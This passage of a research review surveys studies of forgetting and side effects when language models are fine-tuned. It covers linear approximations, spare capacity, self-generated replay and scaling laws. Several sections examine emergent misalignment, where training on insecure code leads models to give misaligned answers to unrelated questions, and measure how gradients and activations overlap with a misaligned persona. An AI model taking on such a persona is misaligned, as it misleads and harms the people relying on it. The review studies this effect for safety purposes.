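But five predictions about forgetting that relied on this linear model all failed. In the smallest network, forgetting a fact took a parameter change about 18 times as large as the largest at which Su and Zhang had checked the linear model. Random variation between batches in a 40-step run was already enough to move the parameters about ten times that far.

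The linear model was still useful for some facts. Before each set of test runs, Su and Zhang estimated how far the margin could shift because the responses changed during training. In 1,436 cases, or 31% of the facts they tracked, this shift was smaller than the fact's distance from being forgotten, and the models forgot none of those facts in any test run. A simpler bound that treated the responses as constant failed in 14 of 112 test conditions, always on facts where the estimated shift was at least as large as the distance.

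All of this used plain gradient descent on small batches. With Adam, the usual choice for language models, the responses stopped scaling linearly with the size of the nudge after about ten steps, while narrow training usually takes hundreds.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured how far a trained model was from its linear approximation. They used LoRA on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, and varied a penalty on movement from the pretrained parameters. On a grammar task, the gap between the two models' outputs was 1.06 with the strongest penalty and 1.47 with none. On film reviews, the gap grew from 1.71 to 3.40 as the penalty weakened, then fell to 2.79 without one. To the extent that the penalty works, it keeps training closer to the conditions under which Awasthi and colleagues proved that spillover must occur, so it is a poor way to avoid their bound.

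Leaving the linear regime may not confine the update either. In the theory of Springer and colleagues, an update can start at right angles to the directions that matter for safety and still turn toward them, because the gradient changes direction as the parameters move. The movement along those directions then grows with the square of training time, and the damage with the fourth power. Early in training, doubling the time would multiply the damage by 16, compared with 4 if the update pointed partly along those directions from the start. They assume that the update turns this way rather than measuring it, because the calculation takes too much computation for large models.

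They did test a simpler score that measures how far a finished weight change lies along sensitive directions. In models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, it separated most harmful training sets from benign ones when all the weights were trainable. It did not clearly separate them with LoRA.

### Overlap between insecure code and harmful answers

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) measures overlap directly, without relying on the theorem, in a 14-billion-parameter language model before any harmful training. It compares the first Adam step on insecure code with the parameter change that would make misaligned answers to unrelated questions more likely relative to aligned ones. The cosine between them was about 0.019, several thousand times the 0.000003 for a random direction. In this model at least, high dimensionality does not prevent the two changes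 from overlapping.

The first step also predicted which questions would shift most over 375 steps of training, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. So a first-order measurement can predict the pattern of side effects well beyond the point where Su and Zhang found that linear scaling broke down under Adam.

It was less good at identifying harmful data. Ordinary chat had a slightly higher cosine than insecure code, 0.023. Insecure code pushed harder toward misaligned answers than the same code presented as teaching material, but only by about 7%. Models trained on the insecure version did not give more misaligned answers than the others. Much of the overlap may therefore come from something common to all text.

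In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of harmful answers on other topics. A randomly chosen insecure example matched the harmful answers better than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model. Chance would give 50%. Both models had already been trained on insecure code, so these results show that the link exists after training but don't show that it caused the models to change.

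*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) examined activations instead of gradients in models with 32 billion parameters. The more a test question's activations overlapped with those of the training questions before training, the more similarly the two sets of activations shifted during training. In one version of this comparison, overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation at a middle layer, against 3% for a control with random directions. At the last layer, overlap accounted for 26%.

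Zhang and colleagues also looked for a training run that learned risky financial advice equally well but with fewer side effects. They tried several learning-rate schedules, but on the larger sets of test questions, no run scored more than about 4 points out of 100 higher on alignment than another run that had learned the advice less well. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not confine the update, just as smaller steps would not confine it in the three-parameter example.

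A confined update may also be hard to specify in advance. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2026) studied five open models and found that the directions that strengthened safe behavior also strengthened useful behavior in general. Blocking changes along those directions would therefore probably interfere with learning the new task. A confined update may still exist, but a simple division of the parameter space into safe and unsafe directions is unlikely to find it.

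## Experiments that vary size and remaining capacity in pretraining

Unused parameters protect old behavior only if training puts new skills into them. Two studies from 2026 tested whether this happens in language models by pretraining models from scratch, which let the researchers control each model's size and how much data it saw. Huang and colleagues varied size and examined which rare tasks a model could retain while it continued to train on common ones. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, also varied how much of a model's capacity was already used before they trained it further. These studies are the strongest direct support for the spare-capacity account.

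### Which features a network keeps

Huang and colleagues began with a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a list of 1,024 random numbers, and each of up to 32 tasks is to compute values from its own block of those numbers. The network compresses the input to N numbers, where N is its width, then computes each task's answer with a separate output layer. A feature is a pattern in the input that a task's answer depends on. Its strength is how much the network reduces that task's error by keeping it.

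If the network drops a feature, its average error rises by the feature's strength times the frequency of its task. The features don't overlap, so these increases add up. A network of width N therefore minimizes its average error by keeping the N features with the largest products, which Huang and colleagues call utilities. Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the data and a rare one 10%, and each has three features with strengths 1, 0.5 and 0.2.

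| Feature | Frequency × strength | Smallest width that keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Common task, strongest | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 1 |
| Common task, second | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 2 |
| Common task, third | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 3 |
| Rare task, strongest | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 4 |
| Rare task, second | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 5 |
| Rare task, third | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 6 |

A network of width 3 uses all its capacity on the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. It could learn the rare task if it saw only that task, so the obstacle is competition from the common task. More training doesn't remove this obstacle. When Huang and colleagues extended their runs from 100,000 steps to 1 million, networks still did about as badly as guessing the average on tasks beyond their capacity.

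Real language models do not follow this rule literally. According to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, they represent many more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap. With this overlap, the loss in the paper's simplified model falls in proportion to 1/width, largely regardless of how common each feature is. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that the supporting measurements in real models cover only the part that turns activations into token scores. Still, a model of width N probably isn't strictly limited to N features.

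### Why common tasks stop overwriting rare ones

A network also has to keep what it learned from one rare example until the next one arrives. In the simplified model, the combined gradient of the common tasks has a length of at most

2√(λδ).

Here δ is the total utility of the common features that the network has not yet captured, and λ is the largest utility of any common feature. In the example above, a network of width 2 that has captured the two strongest common features has δ = 0.18, so the limit is 2√(0.9 × 0.18), or about 0.8. A network of width 3 can also capture the third feature, and once it does, δ is 0 and the common task stops changing the network.

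Width 3 is still not enough for the rare task. A step toward the rare feature displaces part of a common one, which makes δ positive again, and training on the common task then undoes the step. Huang and colleagues proved that a rare feature can take over a place only if its utility exceeds that of the weakest common feature the network holds. Here the rare feature's utility is 0.1 and the weakest common feature's is 0.18, so the network can't learn the rare feature until width 4 provides a free place.

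The time between rare examples also matters. Suppose a network has a single neuron that serves both tasks. A rare example turns the neuron slightly toward the rare task, and each common example then multiplies that turn by 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, 82% of the turn remains after 10 common examples but only 13% after 100, so a network that sees rare examples 100 steps apart nearly starts over each time. If the network has a second neuron, each task can use its own.

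This predicts that long gaps should hurt a narrow network more than a wide one, even if both see the same total number of rare examples. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rarest task for a set number of steps and then supplying all the missed examples in one batch. If a task makes up 0.06% of the data, the network gets about 390 rare examples at once after a gap of 1,280 batches of 512 examples.

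Networks of every width learned less of the rare task when the gaps between special batches were longer, but the decline was much steeper in narrow networks. A narrow network picked up some of the task from each special batch and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wider networks retained enough for learning to accumulate across batches.

### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then pretrained OLMo models, whose design and training data are public, at five sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The models differed mainly in width and were trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The researchers inserted two made-up tasks into this text, using 100 randomly chosen tokens to stand for the numbers from 0 to 99. In one task, the model had to predict whether the first of two such tokens stood for the smaller number. In the other, it had to predict the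 token for the sum of the two numbers, ignoring any hundreds.

Half of the 10,000 possible pairs never appeared in training, so memorizing answers was not enough to pass the test. The frequency of examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

Larger models learned much rarer versions of both tasks, and they also answered the unseen pairs correctly. At 10 to 100 examples per batch, their advantage on the comparison task was largely due to being further along in training, since models of all sizes that predicted ordinary text equally well also did about equally well on the task. But at one example per batch, the smaller models leveled off one after another while larger ones kept improving.

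Spacing mattered here too. When the researchers inserted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in every batch, the loss on the task was higher, although the total number of examples was the same.

To test whether interference explained this, they measured gradients in models that received 100 comparison examples every 100 batches. They took the gradient of the loss over all 10,000 pairs as the rare-task direction and computed its cosine with the part of each batch's gradient that came from ordinary text. The cosine was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and about 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model. On average, then, learning from ordinary text hardly moved the larger model's parameters along the rare-task direction.

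A positive cosine means that the steps for ordinary text would, on average, have helped the rare task slightly. The 20-million figure is therefore evidence that the two are strongly coupled, and the harm would have to come from variation in the cosine. Huang and colleagues report that the cosine swung widely from batch to batch in this model, and they attribute the overlap mostly to random collisions. They measured only the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients for the task, so other layers could behave differently.

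Extra dimensions should reduce random overlap between gradients. Each neuron in the larger model connects to 2,048 activations, compared with 192 in the smaller one. If the researchers picked the same number of neurons in each, the larger model's gradients have about 11 times as many entries, and random overlap should shrink by a factor of √11, or about 3.3. The reported spread shrank by a factor of 4.5, from 0.09 to 0.02.

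These experiments were very unlikely to find overlap that comes from shared concepts. In the regression model, no two tasks share a feature, by construction. In the OLMo models, the assignment of numbers to tokens was arbitrary, so predicting ordinary text would make little use of it. The gradient measurements are good evidence that size reduces accidental overlap, but they don't show what happens to two behaviors that draw on the same concept.

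### Measuring how full a model is

Huang and colleagues did not test models that had little capacity left after training on large amounts of data. Such a test requires a measure of how much a model has stored. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this in bits by training small GPT-style models on random strings of 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so a string contains 704 bits, and no pattern in the other strings helps a model predict it. If a trained model's predictions allow the string to be encoded in 100 bits, the model has stored the other 604.

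As the training set grew, the total information stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision was not used for storage.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, counted only stored facts that a model could use, such as the birth dates and employers in made-up biographies. Their models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

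The rest of the training data also affects how much useful knowledge a model stores. In one of their experiments, seven of every eight training tokens were junk, and the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge. Putting a special token in front of the useful texts reduced that factor to 2. The parameters could therefore have held more useful knowledge, but training had used them for junk.

Other methods give different estimates. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found up to 2.0 bits for each parameter that LoRA adds to a pretrained model. Marek and colleagues assume a range of 2 to 4 for modern language models. Ordinary text is not random, so nobody can directly calculate how many bits a given model has left. A rough substitute is the number of pretraining tokens per parameter.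 At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter has 0.18 bits of storage for each token, and one trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter has about 0.0002.

Model builders often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 for each of its 8 billion parameters. Marek and colleagues cite ratios of up to 60,000 for small models built to be cheap to run.

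Morris and colleagues also mention a theory that a model begins to generalize when it can no longer store its data points separately and has to share information between them. If so, sharing increases as remaining capacity runs out, which fits poorly with the idea that only larger models learn some abstract features.

### English and Spanish in a small model

Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million parameters on mixtures of English and Spanish web text. After 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter, no mixture gave a low loss in both languages. Models trained on more Spanish predicted Spanish better and English worse.

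They then took two pretrained models of this size, one trained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and trained them further on Spanish. In both runs, a penalty discouraged the model from changing its predictions on text like its pretraining data. The model pretrained on less data improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The other got worse in English with every gain in Spanish, and adjusting the penalty only changed the balance between the two.

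In a larger set of runs, the researchers kept the model size at 6 million parameters and varied the number of pretraining tokens in between. They trained each model until it reached a fixed loss on the new language or had gone through the data 100 times. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a lot. With a strong penalty, the models forgot less, but those with the longest pretraining failed to reach the target.

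This design is valuable because a comparison between a small and a large model changes many things at once. The large model has wider layers, which can make its training lazier, usually predicts text better to begin with, and may have learned different concepts. Adding earlier data to a model of fixed size reduces its remaining capacity without changing its width or number of parameters. If forgetting still increases, a difference in width can't be the reason. Released models rarely allow such a comparison because their makers change data and training methods along with size, so mixed results like those of *CapTrack* are hard to interpret.

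Marek and colleagues also pretrained models of different sizes to the same loss, and the larger ones forgot less. This rules out the explanation that larger models forget less only because they start at a lower loss. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because a larger model reaches a given loss after reading fewer tokens. The larger models therefore had less data stored in them as well as more parameters.

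### Lack of room or fragility

Longer pretraining may make a model more sensitive to changes in its parameters, as well as using up its capacity. Springer, Goyal and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on different amounts of text and then added random noise to the parameters. For a fixed amount of noise, the damage to the model's predictions grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. Because random noise contains nothing to learn, the damage could not have come from new knowledge competing with old knowledge for space.

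The released model OLMo-1B showed similar effects. It was better after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 2.3 trillion, but after instruction training the 3-trillion version scored up to 3% lower on one benchmark and about 2% lower on others. OLMo-7B showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens. This fits the spare-capacity account, because 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for the larger model, compared with 3,000 for the smaller, but it fits growing fragility equally well.

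The two explanations are not entirely separate, since a nearly full model may be fragile because it depends on the exact values of more of its parameters. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, show that they can come apart. At the end of pretraining, the gradient of the average loss is close to zero, so the damage from a small update depends mainly on how sharply the loss curves upward along it:

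forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature.

The damage grows with the square of the distance moved and in proportion to the curvature. To reduce curvature, Watts and colleagues used a method that computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, so training favors settings that still work well after small changes. They compared it with standard training, using models that all had 60 million parameters and were pretrained on 192 billion tokens. After both groups were trained further on code to the same level of skill, the pretraining loss had risen by about 0.5 in the standard models and about 0.1 in the lower-curvature models.

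The advantage also held between models with equal pretraining loss, and it grew with longer pretraining. Much of the extra forgetting in heavily trained models may therefore come from the parameter values that ordinary pretraining produces. The optimizer used after pretraining also affects forgetting. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) changed one constant of the Adam optimizer, only for the parameters that produce the output token scores. In a model with 410 million parameters, this reduced forgetting by 56% after training on code, and the model learned the code 10% better.

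So the increase in forgetting with longer pretraining is weaker evidence for a lack of spare capacity than it seems. I find the results from mixtures of English and Spanish more convincing. Those models were trained on both languages throughout pretraining and still could not predict both well, which fragility under later updates can't explain. The failures under a strong penalty also suggest a lack of capacity, although a model might instead miss the target within 100 passes because it learns slowly.

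### Replay with self-generated text

The penalty in these experiments is a form of replay. Normally, replay requires the old training data, which companies seldom publish. But pretraining teaches a language model to imitate its data, so the model can write a substitute. Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before the new training, give it only the marker that opens a document, and let it write at random. They then minimize

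loss on the new data + λ × (change in predictions on the replayed text),

where λ sets how strongly the penalty counts.

They measure the change in predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the copy and the model in training give to every possible next token. If the copy gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, the penalty is about 0.01 when the model in training gives them 85% and 15%, and about 0.23 when it gives them 60% and 40%. A simpler version trains the model to predict the replayed text. On text the copy generated, this has the same effect on average but is noisier, because it uses only the one token that the copy wrote at each step.

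In a small test, a model with 2 million parameters learned to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, and finally to add modulo 1,000. In ordinary training, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as it learned the next one, but with self-generated replay it did not forget any of them.

Marek and colleagues also pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of general text and then trained it on mathematics. The divergence penalty reduced forgetting the most, and self-generated text worked about as well as the real pretraining data. With LoRA, the model learned less mathematics and forgot more than it did with ordinary training.

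Marek and colleagues' largest test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with about 1 billion parameters. Given only the opening marker, the model generated varied text, including the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and the first lines of a Python program. They then trained it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Ordinary training lowered its average score on three tests of general knowledge and science. The divergence penalty prevented nearly all of this drop, whether the replayed text came from Llama itself or from another model's pretraining data. Training on the other model's data without the penalty made forgetting worse, probably because Llama then had to learn a second new kind of text.

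To compare the effects of replay and model size, the researchers pretrained models of many sizes on different amounts of text, then trained each on mathematics to the same final loss. They expressed forgetting as the share of pretraining that a model had in effect lost. Among models with equal pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less, with or without replay, but adding replay reduced forgetting much more than using a larger model.

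If replay can prevent forgetting without adding parameters, the network already had enough capacity and ordinary training had not used it, as in the three-parameter example of the previous section. A network's size sets a lower limit on how much it forgets, and models trained without replay often forget much more than that.

Replay can also reduce the gain on a new task. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) fixed the total number of training examples at 256 and used 59 of them for replay. Average forgetting on held-out tasks was 5.0% when the replayed examples were random and 3.5% when the model itself proposed the tasks to preserve, but the gain on the new task also fell, from 0.98 to 0.49 percentage points. Developers already use self-generated replay. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing text written by the unmodified Nemotron 3 Super model with some of that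 model's original training data.

### Applying these results to narrow training

Most of Marek and colleagues' models had at most 46 million parameters, because the researchers needed models small enough to fill. They also inferred remaining capacity from model size and pretraining loss instead of measuring it. The Hubble models of Wei, Godbole and colleagues are larger, with 1 or 8 billion parameters, and were trained on controlled amounts of data, either 100 or 500 billion tokens. But that is at most 500 tokens per parameter, far below the 17,000 at which the small models had to trade performance in one language for performance in the other.

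Huang and colleagues trained larger models, but only in pretraining, where examples of the common tasks keep appearing. These examples act as built-in replay, so if a training step for a rare task damages a common one, the next batches repair it. Narrow training on insecure code includes no batches of common tasks to repair such damage.

Lack of capacity is also an unlikely cause of emergent misalignment. Suppose each of the 6,000 insecure answers contains 200 bits that the model could not already predict, for a total of 1.2 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can store 2 billion bits, so the new data would take up 0.06% of its capacity. Even a full model would have to overwrite very little to fit it. If narrow training instead strengthens a persona that the model already represents, the model may need to store hardly anything new.

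Both studies measured abilities, through prediction loss and through accuracy on inserted tasks and benchmarks, so they would miss a change in a model's traits that didn't affect those scores.

The same gap affects replay. Text that a model writes from an opening marker consists mostly of articles, stories and code, so the penalty keeps the model's predictions stable on that kind of text. Such text may rarely include requests for advice or questions about what the model would do with power. The penalty could still prevent a trait shift if the same persona also influences how the model continues ordinary documents, but Marek and colleagues did not test this.

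## Forgetting measured in pretrained models of different sizes

Some researchers who fine-tuned language models of several sizes have reported that larger models forget less, others that they forget more, and others that size makes no difference. They measured forgetting in different ways and held different things constant when comparing small models with large ones, which explains much of the disagreement.

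### A scaling law for forgetting

The most systematic evidence that larger models forget less is a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts a result from quantities such as model size. The law comes from *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025). The researchers pretrained five GPT-style models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then trained them on 12 kinds of new text, such as scientific papers, emails and mathematics problems. They used between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of new text and mixed in up to 5% pretraining text.

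They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on old text, at the point where each model predicted unseen new text best. Across 1,500 runs, this formula fitted the results well:

loss after = loss before + A × Dᵝ / ((1 + Bp) × N)ᵅ + E.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of new text, and p is the share of old text in the mixture. The researchers fitted the other five constants separately for each kind of new text.

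For scientific papers, α is 0.74 and β is 0.30. Making the model 10 times larger therefore divides the middle term by 5.5, and using 10 times more new text doubles it. After 30 million tokens of scientific papers, the formula gives these rises in loss on old text:

| Parameters | No old text mixed in | 1% old text mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.11 | 0.07 |

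E adds about 0.06 to every entry, and a larger model does not reduce it. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to fine-tuning at a higher learning rate than the one used at the end of pretraining, which undid part of the benefit of lowering the rate.

On scientific papers, the smaller models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining. This percentage seems to measure how much pretraining was undone, not the loss itself. Loss falls quickly early in pretraining and slowly later, so a modest rise can undo most of a long pretraining run. The larger models lost a smaller share of their progress, but their pretraining used so much more compute that this share represented more computing time.

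Mixing in 1% of old text prevented most of the forgetting without making the models worse on the new text. In one run, this took only about 600,000 old tokens. In the formula, old text has the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters by 1 + Bp, where p is the share of old text and B depends on the new text. With p at 1%, that factor is 3.6 for legal text and 92 for mathematics problems, which differ much more from the pretraining data. The old text has to be varied. When the researchers repeated a small sample of it many times, the model memorized the sample and forgot more of the other pretraining data.

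Bethune and colleagues suggest that small models have to divide their capacity between old and new text, while large ones have room for both. The results fit this explanation. All five models were pretrained on 100 tokens per parameter, so they were probably about equally full, and the same amount of new text took up a smaller share of a larger model's capacity.

But the learning rate also differed between models. The researchers set it to a thirtieth of each model's highest pretraining rate, so the rate for the two largest models was 30% of the rate for the other three. A lower rate can reduce forgetting by itself, so the formula may overstate how much size reduces forgetting.

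The law also predicted results for larger models from smaller ones. When the researchers fitted it only to models with up to 334 million parameters, trained on up to 3 million new tokens, its average error on larger models and datasets was 0.83% of the total loss. If the loss is about 3, though, that error is 0.025, nearly a quarter of the rise in loss that the formula gives for the largest model in the table.

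### Forgetting with a fixed amount of new text

*A Deafening Silence* covers a wider range of sizes, using open Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured how much its loss rose on English text and code. They report the rise in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. When loss rises by 1 nat, the probability the model gives the correct next token typically falls by a factor of about 2.7.

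Forgetting fell from 3.1 nats in the smallest model to 0.66 at 410 million parameters, 0.47 at 1.4 billion, 0.11 at 6.9 billion and 0.10 in the largest model. A rise of 3.1 nats makes the correct token about 22 times less probable, and a rise of 0.10 about 10% less probable. The smallest model broke down at the learning rate the researchers had selected for it, so the 3.1 figure exaggerates the effect of size. At a tenth of that rate, the model forgot 1.45 nats.

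The researchers do not conclude that large models resist forgetting. With a fixed budget, the smallest model saw 0.25 new tokens per parameter and the largest 0.003, so the comparison cannot separate size from exposure. They call forgetting in the large models "deferred rather than absent". In longer runs, it grew from 0.24 to 0.31 nats between 40 million and 160 million tokens in the 6.9-billion model, and from 0.04 to 0.08 in the 12-billion model. (These figures start from different values than the ones above because the longer runs followed different learning-rate schedules.)

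Forgetting continued, but slowly. Four times as much new text multiplied forgetting by 1.3 in one model and 1.7 in the other, both within the range of 1.1 to 1.9 implied by the scaling law's exponents. If the 12-billion-parameter model's trend continued, it would need dozens of times as much Korean text as the 1.4-billion-parameter model to forget as much, although it is only about nine times larger. Two checkpoints are weak evidence for a trend, but they suggest that size gives some protection beyond spreading the new text over more parameters.

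Whether deferred forgetting matters depends on how much data the training uses. Someone who trains a model on 6,000 coding examples doesn't usually collect more examples because the model is larger. For them, the relevant comparison is at equal tokens, and the deferred forgetting may never occur.

Factors other than size also had large effects on forgetting. Among models with 1 to 1.4 billion parameters, TinyLlama forgot 0.36 nats after the Korean training and OLMo-2 forgot 1.14. The choice of new data had an even larger effect. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model forgot about 0.04 nats after training on mathematics, 0.08 after code and 0.66 after Korean, although the sets of old text differed slightly.

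### Reports that larger models forget more

In an early report, *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found the opposite, with larger models forgetting more. They trained BLOOMZ models on five writing tasks in a row, such as simplifying text and composing headlines, and measured the drop in test scores relative to the original scores, averaged over the five stages. On questions about academic subjects, the average drop was 9.5% for the 1.1-billion-parameter model, 10.7% at 1.7 billion, 14.6% at 3 billion and 18.4% at 7.1 billion.

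These questions had four options, so guessing gives a score of 25%. The smallest model's score fell from 27.2% to 23.8%, and the largest model's from 33.1% to 25.6%. Luo and colleagues noted that all the models ended close to the guessing score and that the larger ones had started higher.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, give a way to correct for this. They assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of k options at random. If its accuracy is a, the share of answers it knows is

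(ka − 1) / (k − 1).

By this formula, the share of questions the largest BLOOMZ model could answer without guessing fell from 10.8% before training to 0.8% afterwards. The smallest model's share fell from 2.9% to zero. Both models lost nearly all their knowledge, so the steady increase in forgetting with size came mostly from counting correct guesses as knowledge.

On reading comprehension, correcting for guessing reverses the result. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 36.8% to 27.3%, and the largest model's fell from 48.8% to 33.1%. Guessing among four options would score 25% on average. The smallest model kept about 19% of its accuracy above that level, and the largest kept about 34%.

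Harmon and colleagues also compared nearly 30 released models, question by question, with the earlier versions they were trained from. They counted an answer as forgotten only if it was right before the additional training and wrong afterwards, so that gains on some questions could not hide losses on others. Larger models forgot slightly less, both after further pretraining on code or mathematics and after instruction tuning. But companies had trained these models with their own methods, which may have differed between larger and smaller models.

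A more recent report of the opposite trend is harder to explain away. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with LoRA on similar writing tasks, using 1,000 examples per task. They measured the average score on six benchmarks before and after training. They also tried penalizing changes in the model's output probabilities.

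| Parameters | Score before | Points lost | Share lost | Points lost with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.1 | 9.3 | 19% | 1.8 |
| 3 billion | 58.4 | 14.4 | 25% | 0.1 |
| 7 billion | 66.2 | 17.1 | 26% | 1.0 |
| 14 billion | 68.3 | 20.9 | 31% | 2.0 |

After ordinary training, the largest model scored lower than the smallest one had before any training. If guessing earns about 20 points on these benchmarks, the smallest model lost 33% of its points above that level and the largest lost 43%, so guessing doesn't explain the largest model's greater loss.

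The learning rate might explain it. Riemer and colleagues chose one rate in trials with the 3-billion model and used it for every size, and it may have been too high for the largest. With a weaker version of the penalty, the largest model lost 11.9 points instead of 20.9 and learned the new tasks slightly better, so much of its forgetting was not necessary for learning them. With the stronger penalty in the table, the models learned somewhat less, but no model lost more than 2 points and the trend with size disappeared.

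Other comparisons don't settle whether larger models forget more or less. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model forgot much less than a 0.5-billion-parameter one after both trained on selected language pairs. Forgetting began at 120,000 sentences and became severe with much larger datasets. *CapTrack* found no consistent effect of model size.

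### Comparing models that learned equally well

Models trained on the same data for the same number of steps may still learn different amounts, and a model may forget less simply because it learned less. *RL's Razor* avoids this problem by comparing models at equal accuracy on the new task. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on chemistry questions, using many combinations of learning rate, batch size and training length. For each size, they plotted chemistry accuracy against the average score on six older benchmarks and drew a curve through the runs close to the best trade-off.

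The larger models started with higher scores, but the trade-off was the same. At every size, high accuracy in chemistry came with a substantial loss elsewhere. (The paper cites Luo and colleagues' 2023 study as evidence that forgetting shrinks with size, which is the reverse of what they reported.)

The narrow range of sizes doesn't by itself explain the conflict with the scaling law. Under that law, the size-dependent part of forgetting would shrink by a factor of 1.6 to 3.5 between 3 and 14 billion parameters, depending on the kind of new text. A change that large should have been visible, unless loss on old text and benchmark scores respond differently to size.

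*RL's Razor* offers a possible reason for the constant trade-off. In its experiments, models forgot more when their output probabilities on the new task moved further from those of the original model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in small image networks and 71% in language models. Measures of how far the parameters had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% in the image networks. A large model might therefore forget as much as a small one if it has to change its chemistry answers as much to reach the same accuracy.

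The trade-off also depends on which training settings researchers try. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to use software tools. Two runs differed by only 1 percentage point on the new task but by more than 9 points on old abilities. The better run used a lower learning rate and smaller batches. In another experiment, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, such settings caused almost no loss of old abilities and gave a larger gain on the new task than an earlier recipe that had caused severe forgetting.

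Joshi and colleagues report the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model. If careful tuning can nearly eliminate forgetting at several sizes, the curves in *RL's Razor* may partly reflect its choice of settings, which included no learning rate below 0.00001. In that case, a larger model would also have little forgetting left to prevent.

Marek and colleagues, whose larger models forgot less at equal loss on the new task, also tested the learning rate separately. They trained models with 6 million parameters at different learning rates until all predicted Spanish equally well. Lower rates reduced forgetting of English up to a point, but required proportionally more steps. Two models that have learned equally well can therefore differ in how much they forgot because of how they were trained, so a fair comparison of sizes would have to tune the learning rate for each model.

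### Which conclusions survive a change of measure

| Study | Parameters | Kept equal | Measure | Forgetting as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bethune and colleagues | 41 million to 1.27 billion | New text, with each model at its best point | Loss on old text | Falls |
| *A Deafening Silence* | 160 million to 12 billion | New tokens | Loss on old text | Falls |
| Marek and colleagues | Mostly up to 46 million | New-task loss and pretraining loss | Loss on old text | Falls |
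| *RL's Razor* | 3 to 14 billion | New-task accuracy | Benchmark accuracy | Stays the same |
| Riemer and colleagues | 1.5 to 14 billion | Examples and learning rate | Benchmark scores and relative drop | Rises |
| Luo and colleagues | 1.1 to 7.1 billion | Tasks and learning rate | Relative drop | Rises |

In the table, larger models forget less in every study that measured loss on old text and in none that used benchmarks. Loss responds to every small change in the probabilities a model assigns, including changes caused by a shift in style or language. A benchmark score changes only when an answer becomes right or wrong, or when the model stops giving it in the expected form. But the choice of measure can't fully explain the difference, because the translation study and Harmon and colleagues scored the models' answers and also found less forgetting in larger models.

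The relative drop is the least reliable of the three measures. Once we correct for guessing, the 2023 results no longer show that larger models forget more. The results of Riemer and colleagues still show this after a rough correction, but they come from a single learning rate. They show that a large model can forget badly when its training is poorly tuned, but they don't establish that size makes forgetting worse.

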